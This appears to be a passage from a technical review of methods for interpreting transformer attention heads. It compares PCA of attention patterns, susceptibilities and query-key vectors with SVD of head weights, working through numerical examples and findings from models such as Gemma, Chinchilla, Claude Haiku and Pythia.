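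But the size of the departure does not reliably show which heads carry out a task. Adler and colleagues examined function vectors, which are sums of a few heads' outputs that make a model perform a task when added to an unrelated prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, they compared ten heads chosen by departure with ten chosen by causal tests, and only two or three heads were in both groups. For naming capital cities, the raw outputs of the causally chosen heads gave 91% correct answers, and those of the heads chosen by departure gave 1%. For translating words from English to French, the causally chosen heads gave 0% and the heads chosen by departure gave 38%.

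### Heads with fixed patterns

Li and colleagues' experiments also separate where a head attends from what it does. Halfway through training, they replaced the attention of selected heads with a fixed pattern. These heads still computed a value for every token, so their output depended on the words even though their attention no longer did.

These values were useful. Fixing the patterns of half the heads in a 124-million-parameter model raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing the same heads entirely raised it by 3.0% after the same amount of training data.

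The difference was larger in a test of memory. The researchers trained models to look up values by key among eight key-value pairs, then tested them on 64. The model with fixed patterns got 54.4% right, compared with 26.2% to 29.0% for an ordinary model and two models with heads removed. The fixed, widely spread patterns alone would have given a researcher little reason to associate the replaced heads with memory.

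Li and colleagues caution that the low variation by which they selected these heads does not measure importance. In one comparison with a longer period of ordinary training, choosing which heads to remove by their effect on the loss worked better. Low variation indicates that a head can work with a fixed pattern, but the head may still do something the model needs.

Fixed patterns also work better when the model has time to adapt to them. Replacing a quarter of the heads with fixed patterns between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%. Doing so after training raised it by 8.2%. The smaller increase is therefore weak evidence of how much the original model depended on varying those patterns, since the other heads could partly compensate. Some models need less adjustment. In Qwen3-4B, fixing 10% of the heads without further training lowered average accuracy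 on five tasks by only 0.37 percentage points.

### PCA on susceptibilities

A researcher who wants to group heads by function can instead apply PCA to a measure of how each head affects predictions. *Structural Inference* uses susceptibilities, which measure how a property of part of a model would respond to a small change in the data, such as adding more legal text or computer code. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a form of linear response theory, the branch of physics that studies how systems respond to small disturbances.

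Suppose a fraction h of the data comes from a new source. The susceptibility is

χ = (1 / nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, evaluated at h = 0.

For a head, φ is the rise in the model's overall loss when only that head's weights change. The angle brackets denote an average over many slightly altered versions of the weights, in which versions with a low loss count more. The number of data points is n, and β controls how strongly the average favours low loss.

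Researchers don't have to retrain the model to calculate this. For a single token in its context, the susceptibility equals

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the overall loss. Suppose a head has only two altered versions, with equal weight. In one, φ is 0.01 and ℓ − L is 0.1. In the other, φ is 0.03 and ℓ − L is 0.5. Changes that harm the model more also make this token harder to predict. The covariance is 0.008 − 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.002, so χ is −0.002. After subtracting each head's average over tokens, the paper interprets negative values as a sign that the head supports the prediction and positive values as a sign that it suppresses it.

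The researchers applied this to a small model with two layers of eight heads each. For each layer, they built a table with one row per token and one column per head, standardised the columns, and ran PCA.

| Component | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit versus other heads |
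| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

Together, the three components explain about 98% of the variance in layer 0 and over 99% in layer 1. The first loads almost equally on all heads in a layer, so it describes what the heads have in common. If every pair of heads had the same correlation, these shares would imply a correlation of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1.

The second component separates heads by function. In layer 1, the two induction heads have positive loadings and the other six heads have negative loadings. Earlier work had identified those six as multigram heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps. In layer 0, the heads with positive loadings are two previous-token heads and one current-token head, all of which feed into the induction heads. A PCA of attention patterns would probably separate the current-token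 head from the previous-token heads, because that is one of the broad contrasts described earlier. Susceptibilities group the three heads together because they all contribute to the same circuit.

PCA forces part of this result. If the first component has equal loadings on all eight heads, the loadings of the second must sum to zero, so some must be positive and others negative. But there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and PCA found the division that matches the known circuit. It did the same in three more models trained from different random starting points.

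The dominant first component is weaker evidence of learned structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that this component explains 71% of the variance in susceptibilities for Pythia-14M. The share rose to 87% when the researchers drew the altered weights from a normal distribution that doesn't depend on the loss. A large common component can therefore arise even without information about which weight changes harm the model.

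Susceptibilities alone also don't show what a head contributes. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) used a related measure to rank 144 parts of a model, and all eight heads of the first layer came in the top 23. On synthetic text, setting the outputs of all eight heads to zero together halved the model's score for the behaviour under study, from 3.56 to 1.78. Replacing their outputs with the averages at each position cut the score by only 3.9%. On natural text, the two reductions were 17% and 12.8%. So on synthetic text, most of the damage from zeroing came from removing the heads' average output rather than what they contribute to a particular text.

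## What does PCA inside a single head add?

Researchers analyse the vectors that a single head computes, or its weights, to find out which properties of two tokens the head compares, or whether it attends to the previous token for two unrelated reasons. A PCA across heads can't show this because it only compares heads, or their patterns, with one another. The two single-head analyses are easy to confuse because software often runs PCA as a singular value decomposition (SVD), but one starts from a table of vectors and the other from a table of weights.

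| Analysis | Each row | Each column | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA across heads | A head or one of its patterns | A feature of the attention pattern | How do heads differ in where they attend? |
| PCA inside one head | A token or a pair of tokens | An entry of the head's query, key or output vector | Does the head handle its inputs in distinct ways? |
| SVD of a head's weights | An entry of the attending token's vector | An entry of the attended token's vector | Which combinations of inputs can change the head's attention? |

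For GPT-2 small, the first table has 144 rows if every head gets one. A table of one head's queries has 64 columns and as many rows as the researcher collects. The third table is the matrix M = W_QᵀW_K, which has 768 rows and 768 columns and needs no text at all. SVD writes it as a sum of at most 64 terms,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where every u and v is a direction of length one and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. If x and y are the residual-stream vectors of the attending and attended tokens, their raw attention score is

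xᵀMy = Σ σ_k (u_k · x)(v_k · y),

leaving aside the scaling constant and any rotary position encoding. A term contributes only if x has a part along u_k and y has a part along v_k. A large singular value means that the head would respond strongly to this combination, even if it never occurs in real text. Explained variance, by contrast, depends on the texts a researcher collects.

### Clusters in queries, keys and outputs

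Anthropic's HeadVis tool includes a PCA view of every head. For each head, Luger and colleagues take the token pairs with the largest outputs, where a pair's output is what the head writes for it after scaling by the attention weight. They then run separate PCAs on the attending tokens' queries, the attended tokens' keys, and the outputs.

One early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps the model work out the width of a line by counting characters since the last line break. When the researchers looked at its attention on ordinary text, they found three behaviours:

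- *Years.* The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- *Split words.* The head attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- *Newlines.* The head attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the behaviour already known.

They coloured the pairs using fixed rules about the tokens, without using the PCA. In all three plots, the first few components separated the colours into distinct clusters. A pattern embedding could easily miss some of this separation. In the examples above, years and split words both involve attention to the previous token, so a distance profile would add them together at distance 1.

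However, the clusters don't give the exact rule for each behaviour. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits 1987 to 1999 the same way. They had not noticed this limit in the attention patterns or in their analysis of individual examples.

The head from the previous section that selects answers to multiple-choice questions gave a different result. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. This could mean that the head has a single behaviour or that PCA missed a division. The researchers therefore passed the learned feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that landed nearby.

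The closest features marked relevant content in other kinds of text. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. For the line-width head's behaviour on years, the same procedure returned only features about years. This supports the researchers' guess that answer selection is one general function, though they examined only a handful of examples.

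Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, not test them, because behaviours may separate along high-variance directions that have no effect on the attention score, or only in dimensions that the plot leaves out.

The first principal component of a head's queries can explain nearly all of their variance without affecting where the head attends. Suppose the queries have two entries, the first always 10 or −10 and the second always 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The first component is the first entry, which explains 99% of the variance and splits the queries into two clear clusters. But if the keys are (0, 2) and (0, −2), the first entry contributes nothing to either raw score. The second entry, which explains the other 1% of the variance, determines which key gets more weight. When it is 1, the scores are 2 and −2, so the first key gets about 55 times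 the weight of the second. When it is −1, the two weights swap.

A more direct test of the line-width head would be to find weights for three separate heads, one per behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this as future work.

### Three components for four answer letters

An earlier study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), did test its components by intervening on the model. It examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. The study identified "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer (A, B, C or D) and raise that letter's probability. Each letter comes before the text of its answer, so the causal mask prevents the letter's key from containing that text. Other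 heads first move information about the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

The researchers recorded the keys at the four letters and the query at the end of 1,024 prompts. They split every vector into its average and a remainder, so that the dot product becomes

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′.

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't favour one of them. In practice, only the last term contained much information about the right answer, so centring the data made sense. In an SVD of the centred queries and keys together, three components held roughly 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the head. For the values, which the researchers did not centre, three components held 80% to 90%.

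On the first three components, the keys form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct letter point towards the matching cluster. The queries and keys share these three dimensions, which is more informative than the number three itself. Four cluster centres that average to zero always fit in three dimensions, and they form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, but the queries and keys could have occupied different sets of three dimensions.

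To test the components, Lieberum and colleagues took queries and keys from a prompt with a different answer, reduced them to three components, and used the resulting attention in the original prompt. This had the same effect on the model's loss as using the full vectors, so the 20% to 35% of variance they discarded made little difference on these questions.

Further experiments tested whether the components represent "Nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. With random capital letters as labels, the reduced vectors recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The altered queries and keys pointed in roughly the original directions but lay closer to the average. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly even without an intervention, and the heads did not seem to contribute. The components therefore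 partly represent position in a list and partly the letters A to D.

*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) uses this picture of answer selection to get an answer directly from one head. It takes the dot product of the query for the whole prompt with a key for each option, then chooses the option with the highest score. The key usually comes from the line break after the option, where it can reflect the option's text. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that none of the answer-selection head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. A PCA restricted to such questions, like the one on Chinchilla, can't reveal a head's wider role.

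### Looking for a chosen property

If a researcher already has a property in mind, it is possible to look for it directly instead of hoping that it appears among the leading components. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, pair each query with two keys. One key matches the query on the chosen property and the other does not, while everything else about the two keys stays the same. The researchers average the product qkᵀ over many matching pairs and over many non-matching pairs, and subtract:

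ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match].

An SVD of ΔC gives the directions that represent the property in the queries and in the keys.

In the two-entry example above, the property is the sign of the second entry. The average product of the second entries is 2 for matching pairs and −2 for the others, so ΔC has a 4 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The method finds the direction that determines the attention, even though that direction accounts for only 1% of the variance in the queries.

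Lee and colleagues trained small attention heads on a task with two known properties. Swapping the parts of two keys that represent both properties moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When it had too few, the head represented the properties in overlapping directions and the count was wrong. Like a direct score, the method can find only properties that someone has already defined.

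### When singular vectors match features

SVD of the weights requires neither prompts nor a chosen property, but its directions are useful only if they correspond to something the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when this happens. They trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, along with a head that should attend when one specific feature is present in the attending token and another in the attended token. After training, M had a single large singular value, with u matching the first feature and v matching the second.

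The researchers also proved a more general result. If a head should respond to only one pair of features, x₁ and y₁, then after training its singular vectors are proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁,

where Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all features of the attending token, and Σ_Y is the same for the attended token. If the features spread evenly in all directions, these matrices only change the length, and the match is exact.

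If they don't, the singular vector points in a different direction from the feature. Suppose there are only two features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. The formula gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.58), which is 30° from x₁ and at right angles to x₂. This lets the head respond to x₁ without responding to x₂, but a researcher who took the singular vector to be the feature would be 30° off.

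Like principal components, singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, so several features can match them only if those features are nearly at right angles too. The toy model also had to reconstruct its features, which was harder when they overlapped, so training moved the features relevant to the head to right angles with the rest. The model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head was meant to detect 20 pairs of them. All 40 features in those pairs matched singular vectors.

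Real features are less evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven they are in GPT-2 and gave their toy model fixed features with a similar range. Even close to the maximum, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was above 0.75 (an angle of about 41° or less). If a head detects more features than it has dimensions, some of them share directions, though most singular vectors in the toy model still matched a feature.

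Nobody can check the match directly in a real language model, because the true features are unknown, so the researchers tested a consequence of it. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few terms of the sum for the raw score should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. In Pythia-160M, they examined heads known to take part in completing a sentence about two people with the right name. By the end of training, one to four terms were typically enough. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, this concentration disappeared, so a few large singular values can't explain it.

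The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. If a term's singular value σ is 5 and the two tokens have projections of 0.2 and 0.5 onto its singular vectors, the term adds 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the raw score. If σ is only 0.5 but the projections are 4 and 3, it adds 6. Keeping only the leading singular vectors, as one might keep the leading components in PCA, could therefore discard the directions that a head uses on a given text.

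### Maps of heads based on weights

This is a problem for the weight-based embedding of Llama 3.2-1B's heads in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. For its distance between two heads, the paper uses only the leading term of each head's SVD:

distance = ‖σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − σ₁′u₁′v₁′ᵀ‖,

where the primes mark the second head. The researchers compared this distance with the similarity of the two heads' attention on 256 sentences, for all 130,816 pairs of heads. The tendency for closer heads to attend more similarly turned out to be slight. It was statistically significant, which is a low bar with so many pairs. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of about 0.005 would pass a 5% test.

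The paper suggests that the correlation may be weak because heads in different layers receive inputs that are not aligned with each other. The formula suggests another reason. Squaring the distance gives

σ₁² + σ₁′² − 2σ₁σ₁′(u₁ · u₁′)(v₁ · v₁′).

For two heads with unrelated directions, the last part is zero, so the distance depends only on the singular values. Two such heads are 7.1 apart if their singular values are 5, but 1.4 apart if their singular values are 1. Llama also uses rotary position encoding, which M leaves out, so the distance doesn't capture much of what produces attention at a fixed offset, such as attention to the previous token.

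Individual singular vectors can still be informative. One head in layer 11 has a pair of singular vectors that responds to festivals and seasonal events, and the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Setting the pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Other singular vectors of the same head seem to respond to places, so a single name for the head would be incomplete. The labels came from an automatic system. According to the paper, such systems can produce plausible labels even for random directions, so the intervention is better evidence than the label.

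*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares only the spaces that the weights span, so large singular values don't influence the result. The same method can compare one head's output weights with a later head's key weights, to estimate how easily the later head can read what the earlier one writes. In a two-layer model, this measure was high for only two of the pairs examined, which linked the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. An older measure that gives more weight to large singular values identified only one of these pairs. A map based on similarity does not show such links, and previous-token heads and induction heads may be far apart on it.

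### How different weights can produce similar patterns

PCA across heads also works on weights. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, give each head a row that contains all the entries of its QK matrix. They don't compare W_Q and W_K separately, because rotating both in the same way changes their entries but leaves the head's attention unchanged:

(RW_Q)ᵀ(RW_K) = W_QᵀRᵀRW_K = W_QᵀW_K.

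In a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer, it took about 16 to 17 components to explain 90% of the variance among a layer's heads. The first component explained only 15% to 20%. By this measure, the heads have very little in common beyond their average.

The result is about as high as it could be. After centring, 18 heads span at most 17 dimensions, and the largest 16 components always explain at least 94% of the variance. Eighteen random heads would give a similar result, because each QK matrix in this model has about 5.3 million entries, and unrelated matrices of that size are almost exactly at right angles. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that their measure describes the diversity the weights allow, which may differ from how the heads behave on actual inputs.

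Attention patterns, by contrast, often vary in only a few broad ways. The eight-number fingerprints of Olszowiec and colleagues varied along only about two independent directions. These findings are compatible because a QK matrix specifies a response to every possible pair of inputs, and real text contains only some of those pairs.

Suppose the first token of every text has the vector (1, 5, 5) and all other tokens have (1, 0, 0). Head A computes a raw score by multiplying the attending token's first entry by the attended token's second entry. Head B uses the attended token's third entry instead. Their QK matrices each have a single 1, in different places, so the matrices are orthogonal. Yet both heads give the first token a raw score of 5 and every other token 0. With ten tokens visible, both place 94% of their attention on the first token. The two heads would therefore look identical in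 a PCA of patterns but unrelated in a PCA of weights.

Real heads with fixed-distance patterns show a similar gap between weights and behaviour. Cheng and colleagues examined heads, including current-token and previous-token heads, that give on average at least 10% of their attention to one distance between 0 and 4 tokens. In each of the three models, a single direction accounted on average for over 90% of the squared length of these heads' queries, keys or both. The weight matrices and their input vectors had much higher rank, so the heads could have responded to many more differences between tokens than they did.

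For heads in the first layer, the researchers traced this to two causes. In Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the vectors of all tokens share a common direction, and the query or key weights respond mainly to it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the constant that the model adds to every query and key is much larger than the part that depends on the token. In both cases, rotary position encoding sets the pattern, so heads with different weights and dominant directions can all attend to the previous token.

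PCA can be misleading inside a head whose queries are nearly constant, because it begins by subtracting the average, which removes most of each query. The components then describe the small differences that remain. These differences may form clear clusters by word type yet have almost no effect on where the head attends.
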